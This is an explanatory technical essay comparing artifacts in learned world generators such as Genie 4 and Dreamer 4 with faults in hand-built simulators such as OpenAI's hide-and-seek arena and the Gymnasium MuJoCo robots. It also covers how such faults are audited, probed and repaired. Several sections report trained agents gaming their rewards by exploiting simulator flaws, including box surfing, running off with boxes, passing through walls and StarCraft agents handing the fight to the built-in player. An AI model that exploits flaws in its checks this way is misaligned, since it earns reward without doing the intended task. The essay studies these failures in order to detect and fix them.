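# Artifacts in learned world generators compared with hand-built simulators

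## Training worlds, artifacts and the argument to be tested

An artificial training world is a computer program that stands in for the place where an AI agent will later work. Developers use such worlds when practice in the real place is too slow or too risky. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) gives the usual reasons: a robot can practise only as fast as its hardware moves, and an agent learning to use computers on a live account may move the owner's money. No artificial world matches the real one in every respect. Some differences are harmless, but others teach the agent habits that fail in the real world. Developers' ability to find and remove the harmful differences may depend on whether they wrote the world's rules as code or trained a neural network to imitate recordings.

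### How an agent learns in an artificial world

At each step the agent receives an observation, usually an image, and chooses an action. The world returns the next observation and sometimes a reward, a number that scores how well the task is going. The policy, in practice a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. A rollout is one run through the world. In reinforcement learning, a training program collects many rollouts and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The program receives only observations and rewards, so it treats a quirk of the rendering code the same way as a law of physics.

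A policy π earns an average reward of ρ(π) in the intended world and ρ̂(π) in the training world. Yang uses the same symbols for the real environment and a learned model of it. The difference, e(π) = ρ̂(π) − ρ(π), is the training world's error for that policy. Training raises ρ̂, which is ρ + e, so it favours policies that do the task well and, equally, policies that end up where the error is large and positive. If one policy earns 0.6 in both worlds, and another earns 0.2 in the intended world but 0.9 in the training world because of some quirk, training selects the second. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* raises the same concern, that an AI that learns from inaccurate physics may become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation.

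### Two ways to make one

In a hand-built simulator, people write the rules and the rendering as program code. The program keeps a state s, which records where each object is, how fast it moves, which doors stand open and so on. It takes the state, the agent's action a and a seed z, the number that fixes the program's pseudo-random choices so that somebody can repeat a run. From these it computes

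s′ = f(s, a, z) and o′ = g(s′),

where f is the code for the dynamics, g is the code that draws the picture and o′ is the next observation. (Strictly, the state must also record how many pseudo-random numbers the program has used up so far.) Anyone with the source code can read f and g, and can print s at any moment.

A learned world generator has no f that anybody wrote. It is a neural network that has learned from recorded data, such as video together with a log of the keys a player pressed, and it produces the next observation by sampling:

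o′ ~ P_θ(o′ | h, a, c).

Here h is the history of recent observations and actions, c is a text prompt, if the system takes one, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The weights define a probability for every possible next frame, and the system samples one. Most of the literature calls such a network a world model. Google's *Ask a Techspert* traces the term's popularity to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yang uses the term more broadly, to mean learned dynamics, rewards and tasks together.

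Dreamer 4, from Google DeepMind, is an example of a learned world generator that produces each frame by removing noise. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) mixed a compressed recorded frame x₁ with random noise x₀ using the formula x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁. They trained a network of 1.6 billion weights to recover x₁ from the mixture, the preceding frames and the player's actions. To generate a new frame, the system starts from pure noise (τ = 0) and applies the network four times, with each pass bringing the result closer to a clean frame. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

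*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes this model as a distribution over the next compressed frame given the action and a fixed number of preceding frames. Dreamer 4's window of preceding frames covers 9.6 seconds, so anything that left the picture before then no longer directly constrains the next frame. A hand-built simulator keeps a closed chest and its contents in its state s for as long as the program runs.

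### Artifacts, cues and exploits

An artifact is a measurable feature of a rollout whose distribution in the training world differs from its distribution in the intended world when the same policy runs in both. The feature might be whether a cup passes through a table or how often a door sticks.

Under this definition, whether something is an artifact depends on the intended world. In the video game Minecraft, the top of a tree stays in the air when a player cuts away the trunk. This is correct behavior when training an agent to play Minecraft, but it would be an artifact when training a forestry robot. The definition also covers errors that no single frame reveals. Half of the data that Hafner and colleagues used to train their agent consisted of sequences in which a player completed one of the tasks. They excluded that half from the generator's training signal to avoid what they call "optimistic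 generations". A generator that learned from these sequences could have shown success too often, even if every frame looked right.

A cue is an artifact that the agent reads because it predicts reward or the correct action during training. An exploit is an artifact that the agent brings about through its actions because this raises its reward. Suppose an agent learns to fetch a named parcel from a caged shelf. If the rendering code draws the target parcel slightly brighter than its neighbours, an agent that reaches for the brightest parcel is using a cue. If the code checks for collisions only twenty times a second, an agent that swings its gripper fast enough to pass through the bars has found an exploit. An auditor has to search for the two differently. The brighter parcel is visible in recordings of any policy that looks at the shelf, even one that acts at random, but the gap in collision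 checking shows up only once a policy moves fast enough to pass through the bars.

### What learned generators can do at present

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, a general-purpose generator, on October 27, 2026, as a preview for selected testers. Paying subscribers got access on November 18, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) describes how users move through the world with keyboard controls while the system generates it frame by frame. Users can also type instructions as it runs, for example to change the weather or add a character. The system generates sound along with the picture, and one of Google's Gemini models monitors the scene and steers it.

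Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the system's limits. Visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer simulations, after several complex edits or while the user moves around. Interactions among several independent agents remain hard to model. The system does not reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and legible text often appears only when the world description contains it. Google's *Genie 4 is now available* also lists intricate physical interactions as an open problem.

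Sources disagree about how long a Genie 4 world lasts. Google DeepMind gives "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. The Indian Express reported a consistent scene for up to two minutes, double the limit of the earlier Genie 3, while Mynavi News, citing the official model page, gives about one minute of continuous operation. news.at's *Genie 4* noted at the October announcement that the company had stated no maximum session length, resolution or frame rate. The sources may partly be measuring different things, since a session can continue after the scene stops being consistent. Google still recommends Genie 3 to users who want longer runs, and Genie 3 stops at three minutes, so the lower figures look more likely for the version subscribers use.

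A minute or two is short for many tasks, but it does not rule out training. Dreamer 4 is the clearest case of an agent that learned inside a generated world. Its task, finding a diamond in Minecraft, takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the generator on 2,541 hours of recorded play. The policy first learned to imitate the players, then practised in generated rollouts that started from recorded situations. Short rollouts could serve this long task because another learned component estimated the reward still to come after a rollout ended. A network also predicted the rewards within the rollouts, so artifacts could affect the scoring as well as the picture.

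The researchers then ran the agent in the game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7%. The version that had only imitated players did worse, and the gap widened as the items got harder. Practice in the generated world therefore carried over to the game, despite whatever artifacts the generator had.

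The generated world did have some artifacts. Human players who tried 16 tasks in it could complete 14, but items in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time. In the larger version of Oasis, an older generator, they could complete 5 of the 16. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis quickly filled in large structures that nobody had built. Researchers call such output a hallucination because it looks plausible but departs from the dynamics the generator was meant to reproduce. The intended world here is itself a program that anyone can run, so hallucinations are easier to establish than in a generator of kitchens or streets, which has no such reference.

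SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for carrying out tasks in virtual environments, has also acted in generated worlds, but published accounts describe testing it there, not training it. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* reports that researchers set SIMA goals inside Genie 3, which was not given the goals and continued the scene from the agent's actions alone. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that Genie 2 could enable the training of future agents, and the company's Genie 4 page still lists SIMA learning new skills in generated worlds under future applications.

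Robotics is further along in some laboratories. Yang cites work in which researchers improved robot policies inside a learned world and needed far less practice on real robots. Google DeepMind describes early experiments with Genie 4, including a simulation of a humanoid robot playing checkers.

### The argument in four contrasts

An audit of a training world is a systematic check for artifacts that could mislead the agent. According to one argument, based on four contrasts, audits work much better on hand-built simulators than on learned generators. Much of the support for these contrasts comes from people who build or promote generators and report the relevant facts for other reasons, sometimes presenting them as advantages.

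An auditor can trace an artifact in a hand-built simulator to the code that causes it. If a parcel is too bright, for example, the auditor can work back from the picture to the responsible line in g. In a learned generator, the cause is distributed over the weights. Genie's developers stress, in Google's *Ask a Techspert*, that the model simulates everything end to end with no game engine. Google DeepMind (2025), presenting Genie 3, called its consistency an emergent capability and contrasted it with methods such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, which depend on an explicit 3D representation of the scene. The company considers this an advantage because worlds made frame by frame are more dynamic, but it leaves an auditor with no stored wall to compare with the wall in the picture. It is less clear how much being able to trace faults to code helps in a large simulator, since a fault can arise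 from two pieces of code that are each correct alone.

The second contrast is between repeatable and random artifacts. Given the same state, action and seed, f returns the same next state, so an auditor who has seen an artifact once can reproduce it, change one thing and observe the effect. Dreamer 4 starts every frame from noise and also adds a little noise to the past frames before the network processes them. Given the same history and action, a parcel can slip on one draw and stay held on the next, so the auditor has to estimate how often the artifact occurs. Some of this randomness may be avoidable, because the noise in a computer usually comes from a seeded program too. Repeatability also makes exploits easier for a policy to learn, because an exploit that works every time is rewarded more often than one that works on one draw in fifty.

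The third difference is the role of the prompt. A collision bug in a hand-built warehouse remains when the same engine runs a kitchen, whereas in a generator the prompt c helps determine every frame. Google DeepMind's list of limits includes two examples, drift after complex edits and text that is often legible only when the description includes it. If a prompt spells out only the target parcel's label, that label may be the only readable one, and the agent can succeed by reaching for whatever is readable. Another wording might remove the cue or move it to a different parcel, so an audit under one prompt would be a poor guide to the artifacts under another.

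This contrast does not hold for every generator. Dreamer 4 takes no text prompt for its worlds, and Hafner and colleagues designed the network so that the agent's current task cannot directly influence the predicted frames. Its worlds depend on the recorded situation from which a rollout starts. A version trained without any video of the Nether, a fiery region of Minecraft, did poorly on starting frames from that region.

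Finally, hand-built simulators and learned generators differ in how they are repaired. A programmer who has found the faulty line edits it and reruns the regression tests, which check that earlier behaviour still holds. A generator is ordinarily repaired by more training, which changes θ. Because every frame depends on θ, a repair in one place can alter behaviour anywhere else. Yang nevertheless sees retraining as the great merit of learned worlds. Yang argues that hand-coded simulators are brittle and that policies trained in them suffer from the gap between simulated and real images and physics. Yang proposes feeding real-world experience back into the generator so that world and agent improve in turn, much as in the older Dyna algorithm.

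Retraining of this kind could correct faults that no auditor noticed, while a fault in code stays until somebody finds and fixes it. The comparison depends on how often retraining introduces new artifacts and how often people leave known ones in place. It also depends on the other contrasts, because a patch requires a located fault and a regression test requires a repeatable run. A hand-built simulator therefore loses part of its advantage in repair if its runs stop being repeatable.

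## How artifacts arise in hand-written simulators, and how they are found and fixed

Programmers introduce artifacts into a hand-built simulator when they approximate physics that would take too much computation to simulate exactly, type a wrong number, leave out a limit that no person would think of crossing, or write a reward term that never takes effect. Unusually full records of such faults exist for two projects, the hide-and-seek arena that OpenAI built in 2019 and a family of simulated robots that reinforcement learning researchers have shared as a standard test since 2016. Both run on MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move and collide.

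### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents, hiders and seekers, against each other in an arena of walls, ramps and movable boxes. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, hiders earn +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earn the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 40% the seekers cannot move and nobody scores.

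In early builds of OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulator, the play area had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, describes hiders that picked up a wall and ran backwards with it forever, so that they always won. OpenAI wrote, in captions reproduced by Packt Hub, that in rare cases a hider learned to take a box and run endlessly. Baker and colleagues also mention boxes, so the object was probably a box. Hiders could run away like this because the reward depended only on who could see whom, and no rule limited how far an agent could go. The researchers added a 10-point penalty for leaving an 18-metre square and, according to Dharna and colleagues, also added walls.

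The next exploit took far longer to appear. Hiders had learned to build forts from boxes, seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders had answered by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. After 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. It was possible because of how the program moved an agent. An agent that grips a box moves together with it, so that

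(m_agent + m_box) · dv/dt = F − friction,

where v is their shared velocity and F is the force that the agent's movement action applies. A person gets F by pushing against the floor. Someone standing on the box can only push against the box, and the two forces cancel. The simulator applied F whether or not the agent was touching the ground, as if the agent carried a small rocket.

Baker and colleagues report no repair for surfing. The hiders learned to prevent it by locking every box before building, which Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* dates to 458 million games, but teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers treated surfing as both a skill and a fault. Their paper counts it as the fifth of six stages of tool use, then lists it among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents exploited.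 Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it but found it exciting. Surfing is a clever move if the intended world is a game with its own physics, but it would be an artifact for a robot that has to carry boxes.

According to OpenAI's account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Both tricks exploited flaws in the engine's contact physics rather than in the game's rules. The engine, MuJoCo, advances the world in short time steps and lets touching bodies overlap slightly, then computes a force that pushes them apart. This works well for ordinary contacts, but a hard push into a corner can probably overwhelm it. The researchers report no repair for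 either trick.

A similar failure occurred in a maze for a four-legged robot called Ant. In *Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, the GitHub user abagaria reported that the robot sometimes passed through the maze's walls. This happened rarely at first, but the agent was earning extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places, and it learned to do so more and more reliably. The user found the fault by plotting the robot's stored positions over a map of the walls, where one path entered a wall near the start and came out near the goal. The report was still open and unassigned when a mirror site copied it.

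### Inspectable and inspected

Anyone with access to a simulator's program can read its rules, but a problem may go unnoticed until somebody reads them with the right question in mind. The force rule behind box surfing was readable from the first game, yet Baker and colleagues write that they expected the ramp defence to be the last new strategy. To foresee surfing, a reader would have had to combine several harmless facts: force works in mid-air, an agent can grip the box under its own feet, and a locked ramp still gives access to the top of a box. The missing edge of the field was even harder to find by reading, because no line in the program referred to it.

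Training, rather than inspection, revealed that agents could surf, and only under favourable conditions. When the researchers removed the random walls and rooms, the agents got no further than the fourth stage, and with one agent per side they stopped at the second. Runs that learned from batches of 8,000 or 16,000 short chunks of experience, instead of the usual 64,000, never reached the fourth stage. A laboratory with less computing power could have run the same program, with the same force rule, and never seen an agent surf.

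Reward curves are a poor substitute for watching the agents. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a test in which learned policies control small armies in the video game StarCraft II. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers involved, told Dharna and colleagues that in the first experiments without extra reward for partial progress, rewards rose and training seemed to be going as planned. When the team looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the test controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. The team changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player no longer took over.

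This case is relevant to the doubt about whether faults can be traced to a line of code. The built-in player worked as its makers intended, and the code that handed over control apparently did too, but combining them produced the artifact. Having readable source code did not reveal the problem. Once somebody had seen the behaviour, though, the code made the cause easy to find, and the fix was small.

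A penalty does not always stop agents from exploiting a gap in a simulator's rules. In a variant of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues rewarded seekers for collecting food and hiders for protecting it, and expected the hiders to build large forts around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and boxed them in during the preparation phase, when seekers could not move themselves but could still be pushed. The researchers tried several versions of a penalty for hiders that came too close to the outer walls. The hiders still learned to trap the seekers in every version, but the training required rose from about 35 billion samples without the penalty to 70 billion when it applied after the preparation phase and 140 billion when it applied throughout. With the penalty always on, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box as a pole to push the seekers away.

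### The corrections in version 5 of the MuJoCo robots

The shared robots are a harder test of the claim that people find faults in readable code, because so many people have used them. They first appeared in Gym, OpenAI's library of training worlds, and now belong to its successor Gymnasium, which the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation says hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used them. Version 1 corrected several configuration errors soon after the first release in 2016, and versions 2 and 3 came out in 2018. Version 4, from about 2022, moved the robots to a newer MuJoCo interface. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* date version 5 to October 8, 2024.

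The Farama Foundation's reference pages for three of the robots, *Walker2D*, *Humanoid* and *Ant*, list what version 5 corrected. Walker2D is a flat, two-legged figure, and Humanoid is a full body with arms.

| Fault | Robots | Versions with the fault | Correction in version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction of 1.9 on the left foot and 0.9 on the right | Walker2D | 2, 3 and 4 | 1.9 on both feet |
| Contact cost always zero | Humanoid | 4 | The term is back, with version 3's settings |
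| No contact cost unless the user switched contact forces on | Ant | 4 | Contact cost always counts |
| Health reward even on unhealthy steps | Walker2D, Humanoid, Ant | Before 5 | Reward only on healthy steps |
| Reported control cost sometimes held the contact cost | Ant | Before 5 | Correct value |

The friction fault in Walker2D came from a single value in the XML file that describes the robot's body. The right foot's friction coefficient was 0.9, while the left foot's was 1.9. A foot slips when the sideways force on it exceeds μN, where μ is the friction coefficient and N is the force pressing the foot down. With equal weight on each foot, the left could push about 2.1 times as hard as the right before slipping. The policy receives 17 numbers at each step, all of them positions, angles and velocities, so the difference affects them only through the way the right foot slides. The developers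 changed 0.9 to 1.9 in a new file, walker2d_v5.xml, and released the result as Walker2d-v5. The right foot now slides less and takes more force to move.

That repair was very easy, yet the fault had been in the file for some six years. Each value looks reasonable on its own, so a reader notices the problem only by comparing the two feet. Videos would not have helped much either, since a limp is not obviously a defect in a stick figure that has taught itself to walk. The correction in version 5 only makes the walker symmetrical again. The foundation says that the robot models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic compared with actual robots, so a walker with equal feet can still be a poor model of any real machine.

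The health reward is a fixed bonus for each step in which the robot stays upright: 1 point for Walker2D and Ant, and 5 for Humanoid, which counts as healthy while its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high. Earlier versions also gave the bonus on unhealthy steps. By default a run ends as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so the error usually added only one extra bonus per fall. That would be hard to notice in a total score, but the foundation says that robots learn faster since the correction.

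Humanoid version 4 never applied the contact cost, a penalty for hard impacts. The reference page calls this a bug in one place but says in another that version 4 removed the term, so it is unclear whether anyone intended the change. The term's weight is 5 × 10⁻⁷, against a health reward of 5 per step, so its absence is unlikely to stand out in the total reward. An auditor would do better to check each reward term separately. Before version 5, even that check could mislead, because the value Ant reported as its control cost, the penalty for large movements, sometimes contained the contact cost instead. Version 5 also makes Walker2D report its reward terms individually.

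### Contact forces at zero, 2019 to 2024

The bug reports about Ant's contact forces are the best test of whether artifacts in written code are easy to see. In versions 2 and 3, Ant's observation was a list of 111 numbers. The last 84 were supposed to describe the forces on the robot's body, such as the ground pressing against its feet. With MuJoCo 2.0, all 84 were zero at every step.

A user reported this in 2019 in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* and linked to the line of ant_v3.py that handles the forces. Another user added that Humanoid had the same problem, and that rewards also differed between engine versions because a contact cost computed from zeros is zero. The line itself was correct, but the values it passed on were no longer meaningful under the newer engine. A maintainer suspected an earlier change to the library and proposed staying with the old engine,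 seeing no compelling reason to upgrade.

Users in the same thread then discussed what this meant for published results, without settling the question. One said that results from different engine versions were not comparable, but that comparisons between two learning methods on the same version were as valid as before. Another worried that a method might beat its rival under MuJoCo 2.0 and lose to it under the older release.

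On February 4, 2022, JamesKCS (2022) reported the same fault in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*. JamesKCS, who was new to MuJoCo, had run 10 million steps of random actions without seeing a non-zero value in any of the 84 contact-force positions. JamesKCS pointed out that the maintainers had closed two earlier reports because users could go back to an engine older than 2.0, even though the project instructed users to install version 2.1. A fix proposed by another user still gave zeros over 100,000 steps. A million steps under the old engine produced forces between −1 and 1, which confirmed that the engine version made the difference. The maintainers closed this report with a code change.

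Version 4 of Ant then left contact forces out of the observation by default. A later bug report, reproduced in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, objected that the experiment behind this decision had compared two set-ups with different reward functions. Version 5 put the forces back in 2024, five years after the first report. Of the 84 values, it dropped the six that belonged to the fixed world rather than the robot, which had always been zero even when everything worked. For version 3 and earlier, the Ant page repeats the 2019 advice that users who need contact forces should install the older software.

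The claim that such artifacts are easy to see holds up well in this case. A newcomer found the fault with random actions and a short loop that recorded the smallest and largest value in each position. Agreeing on a repair that users could install took years. The friction fault, by contrast, was trivial to repair but went unnoticed until somebody compared two numbers. An artifact in a hand-built simulator can therefore be easy to see but hard to fix, or the reverse.

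Some faults are fixed sooner. In June 2025 the developers added a rainy option to Taxi, a small driving puzzle in the same library. It did not behave as documented, and they corrected it in April 2026. In the Pusher task, the block that a robot arm has to push was lighter than air, and developers noticed only when the task misbehaved under MuJoCo 3.

### What the code provides and what its readers provide

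Written code made these repairs precise and the faults reproducible, regardless of how careful the maintainers were. Changing the friction of one foot did not affect the other, and the corrections to Walker2D did not affect robots without the fault. The Farama Foundation's version notes say that Half Cheetah, another of the robots, behaves identically in versions 4 and 5. Because a fault in code stays the same until someone edits it, JamesKCS could check in 2022 exactly what somebody else had described in 2019. Anyone can also load the old and new walkers side by side to measure how the uneven feet affected training.

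Detection depended much more on people. Someone had to know that the two feet should match, that a robot standing on the ground should register a force, or that an agent should not be able to row itself along on a box. The source code specifies only what the program does, so it doesn't contain this knowledge of what the program should do. Even a plain contradiction can stay in public view, as on the Humanoid page, which gives the simulator's time step as 0.001 seconds but calculates with 0.003 in the same sentence.

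People also had reasons to leave known faults alone. Researchers use benchmarks to compare new results with old ones, and every correction breaks some of those comparisons. The foundation moved versions 2 and 3 to a separate package so that users who could not upgrade could still run them. A company that trains agents in a private simulator has less need to preserve old scores, and more to lose if an agent fails in the real world. But far fewer people can inspect its code than can inspect Gymnasium's, where thousands of people missed a mismatched pair of feet for years. It would be unwise to assume that a private simulator has fewer faults unless somebody has paid to have its code inspected.

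Developers found many of the exploits by training agents, which requires no access to source code. The agents found the unbounded field, the surfing boxes and the gaps in the maze walls by trying actions and collecting reward, and the developers then watched recordings or plotted positions. Developers can run the same search in a learned world generator. Having the source code helped at the next step, when developers wanted to know why a box moved with an agent standing on it and could find the rule that applied the force.

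## How artifacts arise in learned generators, and why they are hard to see

Artifacts in a learned generator come from situations missing in the training data, detail lost in compression, and errors that re-enter the system as input, rather than from a value someone entered incorrectly, such as friction. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) followed such errors through a generator stage by stage. This was possible because all their video came from hand-built simulators, which they could run alongside the generator to see what should have happened.

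Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video at 15 frames a second, from 65,600 runs across 210 tasks. The tasks include walking, handling objects with robot arms, navigating mazes and playing Atari games. Recordings of experts alone lack variety, so Hansen and Wang also recorded random actions, experts with scrambled or noisy actions, and people playing with a keyboard. They trained a generator on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten. The generator follows the Dreamer 4 recipe but is smaller, with about 350 million weights.

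### One frame through the generator

Each frame is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. An encoder network with 50 million weights compresses these into a code of 4,096 numbers between −1 and 1. Hansen and Wang trained it together with a decoder of the same size. They hid up to 90% of each frame and adjusted both networks so the decoder could redraw the hidden parts from the code. The code therefore keeps whatever helped redraw the training images, which is not necessarily what an agent needs to know.

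A dynamics network with 250 million weights then predicts the code of the next frame from the preceding codes and the agent's action, removing noise in a few passes as Dreamer 4 does. The decoder turns the predicted code into an image, and the code joins the history used to predict the following frame. Since the history covers only 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds, it soon consists entirely of the generator's own output, with no recorded frames to keep the scene consistent.

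### Wrong scenes, ignored actions and impossible events

The encoder and decoder can get a scene wrong before anything has moved. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, they may redraw the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a different maze from the training data. Hansen and Wang call this perceptual hallucination. They measured the accuracy of redrawn frames in decibels, where an increase of ten means a tenth of the squared error per pixel. The frames scored 38.3 decibels on ten familiar tasks and 17.3 on ten unfamiliar ones, so the squared error was more than a hundred times larger on the unfamiliar tasks.

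Compression alone does not explain this gap. The researchers also tested four encoder-decoder pairs that other developers had already trained on far larger image collections. None lost as much as one decibel between the familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The best scored slightly below Hansen and Wang's pair on the familiar tasks and 19 decibels above it on the unfamiliar ones.

The dynamics network can also fail by predicting a likely next frame that depends little on the action. If a gripper closes when it reaches a parcel in nearly all recordings, the network can predict the closing from the picture alone, and the gripper may close on screen even when the agent keeps it open. An agent that trains in such a world gets credit for outcomes it did not cause. Hansen and Wang call this failure action marginalization, because the prediction amounts to an average over the actions that usually occur.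 To detect it, they shuffle the actions among recordings and count them as ignored if the prediction error grows by less than 10%. On the ten unseen tasks, the error grew by 12%.

Scene divergence appears in longer rollouts, when the generator produces an event that could not happen in the intended world. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point is scored. The researchers count a rollout as divergent if its frames match the true ones no better than a frozen copy of the last real frame. On the unseen tasks, the generated rollouts scored 12.4 decibels worse than the frozen copy.

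Much of that deficit probably came from the encoder and decoder, which could not draw these scenes. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics network on the new tasks, the deficit shrank by about one decibel. An error that shows up in a rollout's behaviour can therefore come from how the first frame was drawn, so an auditor has to test the stages separately to find the cause.

### Looking for the cause inside the network

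Testing the stages separately narrows the cause to a network with tens or hundreds of millions of weights. For the MuJoCo walker with unequal feet, the search ended at the number 0.9 in a file, but a generator has no single number that makes a ball return to play. During training, each batch of recordings changes almost every weight slightly to reduce the average error over all kinds of frames, and almost every weight then helps compute each new frame. Many different combinations of small changes could make the ball's return more or less likely. Calculating how strongly each weight influences it would most likely produce a very long list of small influences.

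Researchers therefore look mostly at activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for each input. They usually use a probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate a quantity such as speed from the activations. Most of this work is on networks that make or analyse video without taking an agent's actions as input, but these are built much like the generators used for training worlds.

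In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) found that probes could recover speed, momentum and the strength of gravity from the activations of three open video generators. They used a physics simulator to render 600 videos of rolling, colliding and thrown balls, so they knew every speed and force exactly. They then added noise to the videos, ran them through the generators and fitted probes to the activations. The probes worked better on the 1–2% of video patches around the ball than on the whole clip. A single time slice was enough to recover the speed. Since a still picture does not reveal speed, the network must combine information from several frames and store the result where the ball is. Kneifl and colleagues could also reverse the direction in which a generated ball rolled by adding the probe's direction to the activations.

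These results locate a quantity at a certain place and time within one video, but not in the weights, because networks of this type apply the same weights to every patch. An auditor could perhaps use such a probe to notice that a generated parcel has the wrong speed, but would still not know which weights to change.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, came closer to asking which parts of a network produce plausible motion. They took videos of possible and impossible events, ran three generators backwards to recover the activations for each video, and fitted probes to those activations to tell the two kinds apart. The probes classified about 81% of videos correctly in the generator where they worked best, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then disturbed each of that generator's 30 layers in turn while it produced new scenes. Disturbing the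 early layers lowered the probes' plausibility scores most, but disturbing middle and late layers lowered them too. The probes detected plausibility best at layer 22, while the most influential layers were around 3 to 5.

Video encoders, which analyse video but do not generate it, also seem unlikely to contain a compact physics engine. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that physical variables are easiest to read in the middle layers and become harder to read toward the output. The activations that encode the direction of motion hardly overlap with those that separate possible from impossible events. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes the direction of motion as a population code, meaning that many units encode it jointly.

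A quantity that probes read well may still be impossible to adjust. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained generators of about 25 million weights on worlds simple enough that they could check every edit. In one of these, Rayworld, two discs drift across a flat field, and the generator receives them only as a row of 128 pixels. A probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities well, accounting for 87% of the variation. But when the researchers altered the activations so that the probe gave a new position for one disc, that disc did not move in the predicted frame.

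The researchers did move the disc with a different method, training a small network to translate a desired state directly into activations and overwriting the generator's own. They think this works because it writes a partly drawn version of the next frame, and that the generator may never form anything like a stored position. In the board game Othello, by contrast, edits through the probe succeeded, since predicting legal moves seems to require the network to track the board. Those edits worked much less well, or not at all, once the researchers simplified the rules.

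Edits through the probe became much more effective when Brodjian and colleagues trained the network to draw each frame of an eight-pixel Rayworld from a viewpoint it could not predict. A generator that lets users look around freely might therefore keep a more editable record of the scene. But the gain disappeared when the drawing step had access to the whole history, and generators such as Dreamer 4 use a window of past frames.

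The best evidence that researchers can trace some of a generator's faults comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026). *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* examines a text-to-video model that, with some seeds, makes objects bounce in mid-air, float or suddenly freeze. For a falling basketball, the path took shape within about the first five of 50 noise-removing steps. It depended on a small group of attention heads, components that control which pieces of information influence one another. Switching these heads off made the ball's path collapse, while switching off many others left the motion intact.

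Li and colleagues attribute most of the violations to the position encoding, a formula that makes patches influence one another less the farther apart they are. If the influence fades too quickly with distance, an implausible position that forms early in one frame can displace better positions in neighbouring frames. When they slowed the fading by different amounts at different steps, the generated motion became more plausible, even without retraining.

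The cause was identified and the repair was small, much like a fix to a hand-built simulator. This may be because the position encoding is itself a formula that people wrote, not something the network learned. The repair improves motion in general but does not explain why one particular ball froze. Finding the cause would be harder for an artifact that comes from gaps in the data.

### How small errors add up

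A generator may be accurate on each frame and still be unreliable over a whole rollout. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, bounds the resulting error in a policy's estimated value.

Suppose that the generator and the intended world give the same rewards, each between 0 and R. Suppose also that at every step, after any history and action, the probabilities that they assign to any set of possible next observations differ by at most ε. One can then imagine running the same policy in both worlds with shared random draws. As long as the two runs have been identical, they stay identical at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. After t steps they are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the expected rewards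 at that step differ by at most

R · [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ] ≤ R · t · ε.

Adding this up over a rollout of H steps gives a bound on the training world's error e(π), here for the total reward:

|e(π)| ≤ ε · R · H(H − 1)/2.

Many training programs discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. The bound then becomes

|e(π)| ≤ γ · ε · R/(1 − γ)².

If a network also predicts the rewards and is wrong by up to δ at each step, this adds at most H · δ to the first formula and at most δ/(1 − γ) to the second. The constants differ slightly between textbooks, depending on how ε is measured.

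The bound grows with the square of the rollout's length. With ε = 0.001, a rollout of 24 steps can misstate the total reward by at most 0.28R, about 1% of the 24R that an agent could earn. Over 2,880 steps, the same formula gives a bound of about 4,100R, which is more than the agent could earn. The sharper expression, before it is simplified to t · ε, gives about 1,900R, or two-thirds of the maximum. This is one reason to keep practice rollouts short, as Hafner and colleagues did with Dreamer 4.

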